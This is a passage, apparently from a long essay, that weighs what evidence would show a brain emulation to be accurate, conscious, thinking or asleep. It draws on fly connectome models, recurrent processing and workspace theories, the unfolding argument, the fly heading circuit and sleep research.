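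Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that a brain model is accurate when a separate trained component produces the movement. The person in the earlier example gave a new fly model a 20% chance of matching a fly's brain. Suppose that, with a suitably trained output network, 95% of good brain models would walk convincingly and so would 90% of bad ones. Seeing the model walk should then raise her estimate of a match only from 20% to about 21%, and her probability that the model is conscious from 3.6% to about 3.8%.

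Clumsy movement is also weak evidence that a brain model is inaccurate. When the hobbyist tried to make his virtual fly groom, its forelegs flailed about. He suspected an error in his own calculation of the leg positions. If that calculation was wrong, the legs would have flailed even with a perfect brain model.

### What the nerve cord adds

Researchers could remove some of this guesswork by copying the wiring between the descending neurons and the muscles. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a map that includes this wiring, the MaleCNS connectome, which covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The Janelia Research Campus and Google released it with their collaborators in September 2026. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synapses, and is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

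With the nerve cord included, a modeller can follow a signal from the eyes or antennae to the motor neurons. In principle, the copied wiring could then produce the steps itself, and walking would be a real test of that wiring. But the modeller still has to know which muscle each motor neuron moves and how hard it pulls, and which sensor on the body feeds each sensory neuron. Brunton and colleagues say that researchers have only partly identified these links, and that the virtual bodies lack realistic muscles and sense organs.

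The new map also lets researchers compare a second fly with the female used for the 2024 model. With only one connectome, nobody could tell whether an unusual connection was a feature of flies in general, a quirk of that individual or a tracing error. Where male and female brains are alike, comparing the two maps begins to show how much individual flies vary. Anyone who claims to have copied a particular fly needs to know this, because the copy's errors would have to be smaller than the differences between flies.

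The release set off the wave of game-playing flies, including one that plays Doom, which Gizmodo (2026) covered. Mineault looked for the source code behind these demonstrations and found that most of those he could trace did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. In some, the developers had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and in others they had adjusted the connectome's own connections until the fly did what they wanted. He thinks the connectome is irrelevant in such cases. He says that getting the full loop to work in an intact connectome is still a research problem.

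### Models of mouse and human brains

Larger simulations exist, but they copy real brains less faithfully. In 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japan's University of Electro-Communications used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a whole mouse cortex with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulated neurons have branches and ion channels and are much more detailed than those in the fly models. But the simulation lacks learning, neuromodulators and realistic sensory input, and it leaves out the rest of the brain.

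It also can't be a copy of any particular mouse, because nobody has mapped all the synapses in a mouse's cortex. Januszewski and Jain still list mapping just a portion of the mouse brain as a future project. The modellers had to fill in the wiring from partial data and general rules, and such rules can easily miss something important. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a map of over 70,000 synapses in a mouse's visual cortex, which showed that different types of inhibitory cell tend to connect to different types of excitatory cell. A model that ignored this would send signals along the wrong routes even if it had the right number of synapses.

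Human-scale models have the same problem more severely. A Japanese group simulated a cerebellum of 68 billion neurons in 2020, and in 2024 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a model with up to 86 billion, roughly the number in a human brain. Brain scans can guide the connections between regions in such a model, but they don't show individual synapses. Januszewski and Jain say mapping a whole human brain is not yet possible. A model with as many neurons as a human brain can therefore be much further from emulating a person than a model with 127,400 neurons is from emulating a fly.

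Mammal brains may also be harder to copy from wiring alone. According to Mineault, fly brains are very similar across individuals, and wiring determines more of their function than it does in the mammalian cortex, where learning matters more.

### The controls that a claim of fidelity needs

Shuffling the connections is the most common control. Shiu and colleagues tested shuffled networks with the constant they had tuned on the real wiring, but a fairer comparison would retune it for each shuffled network. This matters even more when a trained network drives the body. If Brunton and colleagues put a shuffled connectome behind an output network trained on the original, the fly would probably fall over, and the result would be uninformative. They would need to train a new output network for each shuffled connectome.

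Using another animal's wiring is a stricter control in one respect, because a worm's connectome keeps whatever structure nervous systems have in common. If the model does as well with a worm's wiring as with a fly's, its behaviour is no evidence that the fly's brain has been copied correctly. Researchers could also swap male and female fly wiring. A good model should feed in much the same way with either, but court differently, because the sexes differ in the brain circuits and behaviour involved in courtship. If the swap changed neither feeding nor courtship, the model's behaviour would probably be coming from something other than the connectome.

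The most direct test of a model's internal activity is to compare it with recordings that the modellers did not use. The Transmitter describes how Turaga's team built 50 models of part of the fly's visual system from its connectome and required them to see as well as a fly does. When the team showed the models simple films, the models' activity agreed almost entirely with recordings from 26 studies of living flies. The models also identified the cells that flies are known to use for detecting motion.

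Finer comparisons have gone less well. Thomas Clandinin and Timothy Currier at Stanford University compared the predictions of connectome-based models with recordings from living flies. The models were mostly right about such things as whether a cell responds more to light or dark spots, but some of their predictions failed, and cells with similar connections did not always respond similarly. Clandinin thinks such simulations give a "sketch" of what a brain area does but are unreliable for single cells. The Carboncopies Foundation wants modellers to compare models with real brains across the whole brain, including when the fly isn't performing a task. It suggests checking whether the model's internal compass behaves like a real one.

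Lesions test whether the model gets its results the way the animal does. Shiu and colleagues predicted that silencing any of six cell types would make flies respond less to water, and that silencing any of five others would not. They were right about nine of the eleven. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 3% of the time, so this is useful evidence, though the sample is small.

Lesion results can't test a model that has been fitted to them. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory silenced sets of neurons in courting male flies, recorded how their behaviour changed and trained a model on the results, a method he and his colleagues call knockout training. This may well improve the model, but only lesions left out of the training can show whether it did.

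For a fly with a body, the most revealing lesion would cut the connection between the brain and the controllers. An experimenter could then feed the controllers random commands, or commands recorded from an earlier run, and move the food. If the fly still found the food, something other than the brain model must be guiding it.

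## Recurrent loops as evidence of consciousness or thought

An accurate copy of a brain's wiring includes the brain's recurrent loops, which are connections that carry activity back to where it came from. Two prominent theories of human consciousness give these loops a central role, so an observer who finds them in an emulation might take them as evidence of experience.

### Why some theories need loops

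The neuroscientist Victor Lamme proposed recurrent processing theory, which is mainly about vision. When a picture appears, a wave of activity runs from the back of the brain towards the front. *Measuring unconscious cognition* describes a review of 48 studies in which Lamme and Pieter Roelfsema found that this wave reaches most areas of the cortex within about 150 milliseconds. They estimated that each cell has about 10 milliseconds to pass the signal on, roughly the gap between two spikes, so it has almost no time to respond to feedback. Lamme thinks this feedforward sweep is unconscious, although it can pick out features of the picture. He thinks experience begins when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones.

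Much of his evidence comes from backward masking, in which an experimenter flashes a picture and quickly follows it with another, the mask. According to *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”*, a picture that precedes its mask by about 40 milliseconds still sets off a feedforward sweep, but people don't consciously see it. The unseen picture can still affect what they do. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people responded faster to a visible arrow if an arrow they couldn't see had just pointed the same way.

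Masking seems to interfere with the feedback. *Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception* cites a study by Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme in which loss of visibility was accompanied by weaker late feedback activity but not weaker early activity. The timing of masking also fits this explanation. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* describes masks that surround a target without covering it, which work best about 100 milliseconds after the target and not at all if the two appear together. Other researchers explain this timing without feedback, proposing that the fast response to the mask suppresses a slower response to the target.

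These experiments make it plausible that people need feedback to see consciously. They are much weaker evidence that feedback is enough, because every participant had an otherwise normal, awake brain.

Loops have a different role in global workspace theory. Its supporters think that the brain's many specialised systems share a workspace of limited capacity, and that we are conscious of whatever the workspace makes available to all of them. When a signal is strong enough, neurons across the front and sides of the brain suddenly begin to excite one another and keep each other active, which the theory's supporters call ignition. Ignition is all-or-nothing and typically happens about a quarter of a second after a picture appears.

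### The Cogitate test

Supporters of workspace theory and of IIT worked with neutral researchers, as the Cogitate Consortium, to design an experiment for which the two theories predicted different results. They agreed beforehand which results would count against each theory. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the results in Nature in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

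The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for rare targets. The team scanned 120 of them for changes in blood flow and measured the magnetic fields around the heads of another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

| What the team examined | Workspace theory | IIT |
|---|---|---|
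| Where the brain carries information about the picture | Prefrontal cortex carried its category but not its identity, and carried its orientation weakly at best | Passed: the back of the cortex carried category and orientation, and adding prefrontal signals did not improve the decoding |
| How activity changes while the picture is visible | Failed: ignition should occur when the picture appears and again when it disappears, but none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this | Passed on category, which the back of the cortex represented throughout, but it did not keep representing orientation |
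| Which areas synchronise | Failed on the agreed measure, though another measure found brief links with prefrontal cortex | Failed: early and later visual areas did not stay synchronised |

Poor equipment is unlikely to explain the missing ignition, because the electrodes detected responses to the picture's disappearance elsewhere in the brain and strong prefrontal responses to its appearance. The evidence against IIT is somewhat weaker, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that IIT predicted would stay synchronised, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for further tests in monkeys and mice.

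The experiment was not designed to test recurrent processing theory, but Ferrante and colleagues point out that the theory shares IIT's prediction about where the brain carries information, which held. They consider the failed prediction about lasting synchrony more specific to IIT. The experiment can't show that feedback produces experience, because every picture was clearly visible and there were no unseen pictures for comparison.

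For emulations, the results mainly weaken the case for treating ignition as a marker of consciousness. When the picture disappeared, people's experience changed without the predicted prefrontal burst, so an emulation of a human brain that also lacked the burst at that moment might be reproducing the brain's activity accurately.

### Loops are easy to find

Loops occur in nearly every nervous system, including the tiny one of *C. elegans*, and in parts of the nervous system that seem to contribute nothing to experience. People with a completely severed spinal cord feel nothing below the injury, but electrical stimulation there can still set off rhythmic stepping movements, because the cord has its own rhythm-generating circuits.

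Loops are also easy to build on purpose. *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (2026) describes a small artificial agent with a loop that makes its response to a stimulus continue after the stimulus has gone. Disabling the loop during a run showed that the loop caused this persistence. The paper explicitly does not treat the persistence as evidence of consciousness.

A badly tuned model can produce activity that resembles ignition, as the runaway loop in Minnick and colleagues' undamped fly network did. A workspace theorist should give this resemblance little weight, because ignition is supposed to make particular content widely available, and the loop held hardly any information about the odour that started it.

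If 99% of conscious emulations and 95% of unconscious ones contained recurrent loops, finding loops in an emulation would barely raise a 5% probability that it is conscious, but finding none would lower that probability to about 1%.

Someone could avoid this conclusion by holding that recurrence is all there is to consciousness. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* includes this stance among many others. Under this stance, a system is potentially conscious if it has structured feedback that lets it re-evaluate or transform information in light of itself, whatever the information is about. *From cacophony to hierarchy* sets a stricter standard in its list of indicators, requiring the recursive flow of information to be widespread. A tiny loop fails that standard, but most whole-brain models would probably meet it.

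### A loop of three units, unrolled

Three units, A, B and C, form a ring, and each is either on or off. At every step, B takes the state that A had one step earlier, and C takes the state that B had. A turns on if C was on or if an outside signal arrived. The ring's output is the state of C. If everything starts off and one signal arrives at step 0, this happens:

| Step | Outside signal | A | B | C (output) |
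|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | off | off | off |
| 1 | off | on | off | off |
| 2 | off | off | on | off |
| 3 | off | off | off | on |
| 4 | off | on | off | off |
| 5 | off | off | on | off |
| 6 | off | off | off | on |

A single pulse goes round the loop forever, turning C on at steps 3, 6, 9 and so on. If I(t) is the outside signal at step t, then C(t) = I(t − 3) OR C(t − 3) from step 3 onwards.

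A network with no loops can produce the same output as the ring. It has six rows of three units, one row for each step from 1 to 6, and each row connects only to the next. The ring's wire from C back to A is replaced by wires from the C in each row to the A in the next. The outside signal at step 0 goes to row 1, the signal at step 1 to row 2, and so on. An observer reads the output from row 1 at step 1, row 2 at step 2, and so on. The output matches the ring's for all 64 possible sequences of outside signals from step 0 to step 5.

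A recurrent network can be converted into a feedforward one, which *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) calls unrolling in space. As *Neural network models and deep learning* (2019) explains, the feedforward network needs as many layers as the recurrent one has time steps. Unrolling a ring of three units for six steps therefore takes 18 units, and the two networks match only for those six steps. The ring's output comes on again at step 9, but the unrolled network has no ninth layer.

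### The unfolding argument

Doerig and colleagues use networks like these against every theory that makes consciousness depend on how a system's parts are connected, including recurrent processing theory and IIT. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements, which they ultimately check against what people report.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system with the same inputs and outputs.
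3. An experiment that measures only inputs and outputs therefore can't distinguish the two. Doerig and colleagues count stimulation by an electrode or magnetic pulse as an input, and a verbal report as an output.
4. Recordings of brain activity can't break the tie, because the question is which brain activity goes with consciousness.

Suppose a recurrent robot and its feedforward twin both say that they see a red square. A theorist who accepts that both are conscious can't also claim that consciousness needs recurrence. If the theorist instead says that only the recurrent robot is conscious, no experiment on the two robots could support this, because both would give the same results. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories on which consciousness needs recurrence are either false or outside science.

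*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a recurrent network of four noisy units with a feedforward chain that gives the same responses after a fixed delay. The recurrent network's Φ is 0.28 bits and the chain's is zero, but recording only input and output cannot distinguish them, however many trials are run. Recording a single internal unit distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

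Investigators can read every unit in an emulation, so they can easily find out whether it contains loops. The unfolding argument is about whether loops matter to consciousness, which investigators cannot determine by inspecting the emulation.

### Replies to the argument

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* accepts that any behaviour of a conscious recurrent system could also come from an unconscious feedforward one. In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) object that experience would then make no difference to what anyone says about it. If so, reports of experience can't be trusted. They think this undermines IIT itself, because the theory starts from first-person experience.

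The charge that recurrence theories are unscientific assumes that recordings of brain activity can never count as evidence. That premise is the easiest to resist. It would count against almost every theory of consciousness, because two systems could always behave alike while differing in whatever internal process a theory picks out. Researchers could instead validate a measure of feedback against people's reports, as they do with other markers. This seems a sound reply to the charge, but every human brain is full of loops, so such research can't show that a feedforward system with human behaviour would lack experience.

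Other critics doubt the equivalence. According to *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*, feedforward copies tend to diverge from the original when someone intervenes on them. In the ring, for example, the output never comes on if B stops working. But if the B in row 2 of the unrolled network stops working, a signal that arrives at step 2 still gets through by way of row 4 and turns on the output at step 5. Doerig and colleagues could answer that the damage is another input and that a larger feedforward network can respond to it correctly.

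*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* also suggests that unrolling a human brain for even a few hundred milliseconds might take "supra-astronomical" resources. That estimate looks too pessimistic for simple layer-by-layer copying. If one unit could represent one neuron for one step of a tenth of a millisecond, copying 300 milliseconds of an 86-billion-neuron brain would take about 260 trillion units. Nobody could build that now, but the argument only requires that the copy be possible in principle.

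*Time consciousness* traces much of the dispute to the assumption that perception happens in discrete moments, with an input at one time and an output at another. A living brain's activity may not divide neatly into steps, but the activity of an emulation that a computer updates in steps does, so this reply does not apply to the emulation.

*When philosophical nuance matters* argues that the unfolding argument describes function too coarsely, and this reply matters most for emulations. The ring has eight possible states and the unrolled network has 262,144 (2¹⁸), so their states can't be matched one to one. The unrolled network therefore simulates the ring but doesn't emulate it in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, nor is it a functional isomorph of the ring in Chalmers's sense. An emulation that follows a brain's own update rule keeps the brain's loops, at least in its program.

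### Loops in the program and loops in the machine

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and their colleagues study what theories of consciousness imply for artificial systems, most recently in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). They distinguish two kinds of recurrence. A system has algorithmic recurrence if it repeatedly applies the same operations to its own earlier results. It has implementational recurrence if individual physical components receive signals that their own earlier activity influenced, as neurons do.

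Shiu and colleagues' fly model has algorithmic recurrence when it runs on a laptop, because each step starts from the results of the previous one. It lacks the implementational recurrence of a brain, because the laptop has no separate component for each neuron. A purpose-built machine with one component per neuron and one connection per synapse would have both kinds of recurrence.

Lamme has told Butlin, Long and colleagues that his theory can be read as requiring only algorithmic recurrence. He has also suggested a more biological reading, in which feedback matters because it engages particular transmitters and receptors that help synapses change. A laptop emulation could satisfy the algorithmic reading, but neither it nor the purpose-built machine would satisfy the biological one.

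The algorithmic reading also weakens part of the unfolding argument. Each row of the unrolled ring applies the same rule to the row before it. Butlin, Long and colleagues treat layers that share connection weights in this way as algorithmically recurrent, so the ring and its unrolled version would both count as recurrent. A critic could still build a feedforward network that produces the same outputs as the ring but whose layers all follow different rules, and that network would not be recurrent on either reading.

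A programmer could also store the values for each time step in a new block of memory instead of overwriting the old ones. The stored values would then resemble the rows of the unrolled network, but the spikes would be the same. On the algorithmic reading, this choice makes no difference to consciousness. That counts in the reading's favour, because it would be strange if experience depended on whether a program kept its old values.

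### A compass that works in the dark

Loops are better evidence of thought than of consciousness, because thinking requires some way to retain information the system no longer senses. The best small example is the fly's heading circuit. Its compass neurons connect to a doughnut-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body, and at any time only those in one part of the ring are highly active. This patch of activity, called a bump, moves around the ring as the fly turns, so its position indicates which way the fly is facing.

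The bump does not depend on the fly seeing anything. *Coupled symmetric and asymmetric circuits underlying spatial orientation in fruit flies* reports that the bump persists after a visual cue disappears and describes it as a memory of the cue's direction. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* reports that the bump also persists when the fly stops moving, and that it tracks the fly's turns in darkness.

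*Coordination through Inhibition* (2021) explains how this could work. Nearby neurons in the ring excite one another, which keeps the bump going without input. Inhibition across the whole ring stops the bump from spreading the way activity did in the undamped smell relay. Another set of connections moves the bump by exciting neurons on one side of it. Experiments on flies in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* trace this movement to a separate population of neurons that signals how fast the fly is turning.

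For example, the ring could be divided into eight positions of 45 degrees each. A landmark puts the bump at position 2, and then the lights go out. If the fly turns by 90 degrees, the bump should move two positions. But if the turning signals are 10% too weak, two full turns in the same direction (720 degrees) move the bump only 648 degrees, leaving it 72 degrees off. A landmark can correct the error when the lights come back on.

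The bump can be wrong about the fly's heading, so it makes sense to say that it represents the heading. The position of the pulse in the three-unit ring depends on when the signal arrived, but nothing in the ring uses that position as a record of the time, so the pulse can't be wrong about anything.

Models can reproduce a compass of this kind. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* describes a model that includes the protocerebral bridge, which the compass neurons also connect to. But neither a model of this circuit alone nor a bump that appears only while an experimenter supplies a heading signal would show that a whole-brain emulation tracks its own direction.

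### When "it is thinking" describes a function

To apply the thin definition of thought to an emulation, investigators should first identify a particular state that might stand for something the system isn't currently sensing, and then test it in several ways:

- **It should vary with something in the world.** Different headings should produce bumps in different places, and the same heading should keep producing the same one.
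- **It should remain useful after the sensory input stops.** In darkness, the bump should not only persist but also move by about the right amount when the simulated fly turns.
- **It should guide behaviour.** If an experimenter moves the bump by 90 degrees in darkness and changes nothing else, a fly that is holding a course should turn to compensate.
- **The emulated network should do the work.** A hand-written rule that stores the heading or calculates the turn would be doing the relevant thinking itself.

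The systems discussed so far do very differently on these tests:

| System | Varies with something in the world? | Still useful without input? | Guides behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-unit ring | Only with when the signal arrived | It persists, but nothing uses it | No |
| Undamped smell relay | Hardly, as different odours give nearly the same activity | No, although it persists | Not according to which odour was present |
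| Trained synapses in the damped fly network | Yes, with which odour came with punishment | Yes | Yes, by making the fly avoid that odour |
| Living fly's heading circuit | Yes, with heading | Yes, it follows turns in darkness | Probably, and moving the bump would test it |

*A unified mechanism for innate and learned visual landmark guidance* includes the compass in a model of how insects find their way by landmarks. The model shows how a heading signal could guide behaviour, but researchers would still have to alter the bump of activity in an emulation to find out whether the signal guides behaviour there.

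If a car's navigation software replaced the emulated network, it might pass all four tests in a tunnel, where it estimates the car's position without a satellite signal. Anyone who finds it absurd to say that the navigation system thinks should require more of an emulated fly too. A reasonable next requirement would be path integration, in which an animal combines its heading with the distance it has travelled to estimate where it is and work out the way back. Researchers could let a simulated fly wander in darkness along a new route. If it then headed straight back to its starting point, and changing its stored distance made it stop in the wrong place, it would be combining two internal states to work out something it could not sense.

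## Rhythms and sleep-like states as evidence

Recurrent loops also produce rhythms. The best known is the slow oscillation of deep sleep, in which a whole population of neurons fires and falls silent about once a second. Sandberg and Bostrom give slow-wave sleep as an example of what a functional brain emulation should show. But slow waves alone don't show that an emulation is asleep, because biologists don't define sleep by its waves. They therefore don't justify inferring that the emulation must also wake, and that it probably has experiences when it does.

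### How biologists test for sleep

A sleeping animal keeps still, often in a typical posture or place. It has a raised arousal threshold, meaning that it ignores weak stimuli it would respond to when awake. A strong enough stimulus still wakes it, and *Drosophila as a Model* points out that this separates sleep from coma. An animal that has lost sleep later sleeps longer or more deeply, which researchers call rebound.

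Until 2000 nobody knew whether resting flies were asleep or merely inactive. Hendricks, Finn and colleagues (2000), in *Rest in Drosophila is a sleep-like state*, found that flies settle in a preferred spot, keep still for up to 157 minutes at a particular time of day, and respond little to stimuli while resting. How much they rested also depended on how much rest they had already had. Science News' *Fly naps inspire dreams of sleep genetics* adds that caffeine made the flies sleep less, and that flies with a defect in a body-clock gene called timeless didn't seem to catch up on lost rest.

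Shaw and colleagues found that a fly becomes harder to rouse once it has been still for about five minutes. Fly researchers therefore came to treat five minutes of stillness as the start of sleep, according to *Current Evidence for Sleep States in Drosophila* (2026).

Rebound is the hardest of these tests to run, because the experimenter has to disturb the fly to keep it awake. *Mitochondrial origins of the pressure to sleep* describes a platform that tilts slowly and then snaps back every ten seconds for twelve hours. *Homeostatic control of deep sleep and molecular correlates of sleep pressure* criticizes the usual practice of comparing shaken flies with undisturbed ones, because the shaken flies have both lost sleep and been shaken repeatedly, and either could explain their later behavior.

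*Divergent evolution of sleep in Drosophila species* describes a gentler machine, which rotates a fly's tube only when the fly has stopped moving. After 24 hours of this, only *D. melanogaster* of the seven species tested showed rebound. The other six also rest for long periods each day, so a missing rebound is evidence against sleep but does not rule it out.

The roundworm *C. elegans* passes the same tests for sleep. Young worms stop moving and feeding for two or three hours before each moult. In 2008, David Raizen and colleagues showed that this state is reversible, that worms in it respond less to stimuli, and that they compensate for losing some of it. Manuel Zimmer's group later recorded activity across much of the worm's brain at once. While a worm is awake, this activity follows a repeating cycle whose stages correspond to commands for crawling forwards, backing up and turning. When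 the worm sleeps, the cycle stops and most of the worm's neurons go quiet, though a few that promote sleep stay active.

Birch does not count this worm as a sentience candidate, although it sleeps. An emulation could likewise sleep in the biologists' sense without having any subjective experience when it wakes.

### Slow waves without sleep, and sleep without slow waves

Flies have sleep rhythms of a sort. Nitz, van Swinderen and colleagues recorded less electrical activity in flies' brains when the flies rested (*Electrophysiological Correlates of Rest and Activity in Drosophila melanogaster*, 2002). In 2019, Davide Raccuglia and colleagues reported oscillations at about one cycle a second in a small group of neurons that connect to the ellipsoid body, a brain region that tracks the fly's heading. The oscillations were stronger when the flies needed more sleep. They look much like the mammalian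 slow oscillation, but they involve one small network, not the whole brain.

At other times a sleeping fly is still and hard to rouse, but its brain activity resembles that of a waking fly. *Current Evidence for Sleep States in Drosophila* calls this active sleep. In *A Paradoxical Kind of Sleep in Drosophila melanogaster*, Tainton-Heap, Kirszenblat and colleagues found a state of this kind when they switched on a group of neurons that promotes sleep. Human brain activity also resembles waking activity during the phase of sleep with the most vivid dreams, when brain waves are small and fast, as they are when people are awake.

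Slow waves can also appear in an awake animal. *Partial sleep in the context of augmentation of brain function* describes experiments on awake, active cats. The experimenters presented sights or touches in a slow rhythm, choosing whatever the recorded neurons responded to best. The cats' brains produced slow waves indistinguishable from those of natural deep sleep, or even larger, because the cortex was following the rhythm of its input. Rhythmic input could also produce slow waves in an emulation.

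*Functions and Mechanisms of Sleep* reports that when rats stay awake for too long, small patches of their cortex fall into sleep-like activity while the rest of the brain remains awake. Slow waves in one region of an emulation therefore don't show that the whole emulation is in a sleep-like state.

### Slow oscillations in slices and dishes

Cortex can produce slow oscillations even after it is removed from an animal. In *Cellular and Network Mechanisms of Slow Oscillatory Activity*, Compte, Sanchez-Vives and colleagues (2003) build on a finding that two of them published in 2000. Slices of ferret visual cortex produce the rhythm spontaneously when kept alive in a fluid with roughly the same salts as the fluid in a living brain. Neurons throughout the slice fire together, the activity spreads at about 10 millimetres a second, and two to four seconds of silence follow. Drugs that block the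 excitatory connections between neurons stop these bursts, so the rhythm depends on neurons exciting one another.

To explain the rhythm, Compte and colleagues built a model with 1,024 excitatory and 256 inhibitory neurons, each making about 20 connections. A few neurons fire spontaneously and set off their neighbours. Mutual excitation keeps the activity going, and inhibition balances it. As the cells fire, sodium builds up inside them and slowly opens channels that let potassium out. This makes the cells harder to excite, until the whole network falls silent. The cells then recover and the cycle begins again. Doubling or halving the number of neurons does not change the frequency. Networks of simple integrate-and-fire neurons behave similarly, although they can't reproduce recordings from single cells in detail.

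Cortical neurons that have never been part of a working brain do much the same. Hinard, Mikhail and colleagues (2012), in *Key Electrophysiological, Molecular, and Metabolic Signatures of Sleep and Wakefulness*, grew cortical neurons in dishes and found that mature cultures settle into synchronised bursts separated by pauses. When they added a mixture of the chemical signals that keep a brain awake, the neurons switched to steady firing, as in a waking cortex. The cultures later returned to bursts and pauses on their own.

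Cultures even show something like sleep rebound. In *In vitro Cortical Network Firing is Homeostatically Regulated*, Saberi-Moghadam, Simi and colleagues stimulated cultures with waking chemicals. Bursts came closer together afterwards, and more so after a larger dose. This arguably reveals the cellular root of the need for sleep. But a dish of neurons has no waking behaviour to suspend or return to. *A Simplified In vitro Experimental Model Encompasses the Essential Features of Sleep* also points out that cultures have no cycle of sleeping and waking unless an experimenter imposes one.

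### A sleep rhythm from two variables

The mechanism is simple enough to work through by hand. Let r be the activity of a population of neurons, which is 1 when the population fires and 0 when it is silent, and let a be its fatigue. The population fires whenever

r − a + 0.8 > 0.6

In this rule, r is the neurons' excitation of one another, and 0.8 is a steady input from outside. Fatigue moves towards 1.5 while the population fires and towards 0 while it is silent, with a time constant of 300 milliseconds.

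Suppose the population has just begun to fire, with a at 0.2. Since r is 1, it will keep firing until a reaches 1.2, which takes 300 × ln(1.3/0.3), or about 440 ms. Then r drops to 0, and without its own excitation the population can't restart until a falls below 0.2. Falling from 1.2 to 0.2 takes 300 × ln(6), or about 538 ms. The full cycle lasts about 0.98 seconds, close to the rhythm of human deep sleep.

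Changing only the steady drive gives very different behaviour:

| Steady drive | Firing stops when a reaches | Firing can restart when a falls below | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.1, which it never does | Silence, after at most one burst |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | A slow oscillation |
| 1.2 | 1.6, which it never does | 0.6 | Continuous firing |

Nobody would think that a model with two variables and a threshold is conscious at a drive of 1.2 and loses consciousness at 0.8, though someone watching only the firing might call these three cases coma, sleep and waking. Compte and colleagues' model switches similarly from slow oscillation to continuous firing when they imitate the effects of waking chemicals on its cells. The two-variable example also shows how easily a modeller could get slow waves from a connectome, since a fatigue variable in each neuron and a suitable drive might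 well be enough.

### Half a cortex that stays asleep

The most striking case of slow waves comes from hemispherotomy, an operation on children with severe epilepsy. Surgeons disconnect one hemisphere, or a large part of it, from the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. Afterwards the child is awake and can talk, using the other hemisphere. The isolated cortex can't move anything and receives no sensory signals except, in some patients, from the nose.

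In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) compared scalp recordings from ten such children before and after surgery. The children were awake for all the recordings, and the later ones were made seven months to almost three years after the operation.

In all ten children, activity between 0.5 and 2 cycles a second grew stronger over the isolated cortex. Colombo and colleagues also measured how steeply the signal's strength falls from slow frequencies to fast ones, a good guide to whether a person is conscious. This slope became steeper over the isolated cortex in every child. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, the slope on the isolated side was now between those of the second and third of the three stages of non-dreaming sleep, while the slope on the connected side still matched wakefulness.

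Colombo and colleagues call the isolated cortex's state sleep-like, which seems the right word because it differs from ordinary sleep. Its waves are smaller and longer than those of sleeping children. It also lacks sleep spindles, brief bursts of a faster rhythm that depend on the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that is no longer connected to the isolated cortex. The tests for sleep can't be applied, because they look for a raised arousal threshold and a return to waking in behaviour, and the isolated cortex produces none.

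They conclude, provisionally, that the isolated cortex has little or no awareness. The evidence from brain scans is less clear. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (2020), Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues scanned two children and found a pattern like that of minimally conscious patients. A later study of more patients found that the isolated hemisphere keeps all the networks usually seen in a resting brain, including one active when people daydream. The researchers suggested that something like dreaming might continue there. Colombo and colleagues reply that these networks can also persist in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in coma, which considerably weakens that suggestion.

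The idea of a conscious fragment goes back to *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020) by Bayne, Seth and Massimini, who all later worked on the study of the ten children. They define an island of awareness as a conscious system that isn't shaped by sensory input and can't express itself in movement. They discuss isolated hemispheres, whole brains kept alive outside the skull, and organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. They argue that these could be conscious and that researchers should investigate, but they don't claim that any of them is.

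Some of the evidence about isolated tissue comes from slabs of cortex that experimenters had cut off from the rest of an animal's brain. A slab of 10 by 6 millimetres produced only a burst of activity every 10 to 30 seconds. A slab of 30 by 20 millimetres, about the size of one fold of the human cortex, produced a sleep-like oscillation at about one cycle a second, because neurons in a larger network have more opportunities to excite one another.

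Bayne and colleagues suggest that isolated cortex may oscillate because it lacks the signals from deeper parts of the brain that keep it active. If so, stimulating it electrically or chemically might restore waking activity and perhaps some form of consciousness. Whether consciousness would return depends on what the deeper parts contribute. They may only activate the cortex, in which case any other way of activating it would work. Or their activity may be part of the physical basis of consciousness, in which case a cortex without them would not be conscious even if its activity looked awake.

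The simulated mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer raises the same problem, since it also lacks a thalamus and brainstem. If it produced slow waves and its builders added a steady drive until the waves stopped, they would have restored the activity of a waking cortex without knowing whether they had restored everything that matters about being awake.

### Why slow waves point away from experience

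In people, slow waves usually mark reduced consciousness. Colombo and colleagues explain that neurons in the cortex fall silent together during each wave, which breaks up the long and varied exchanges between regions that consciousness seems to need. But people can also be conscious during slow waves. When researchers woke people from non-REM sleep, 12% to 45% of reports described a dream, depending on the study, and people with the genetic condition Angelman syndrome are conscious despite very strong slow waves. Still, a large survey found no experience in about 70% of cases for the deepest stage of sleep.

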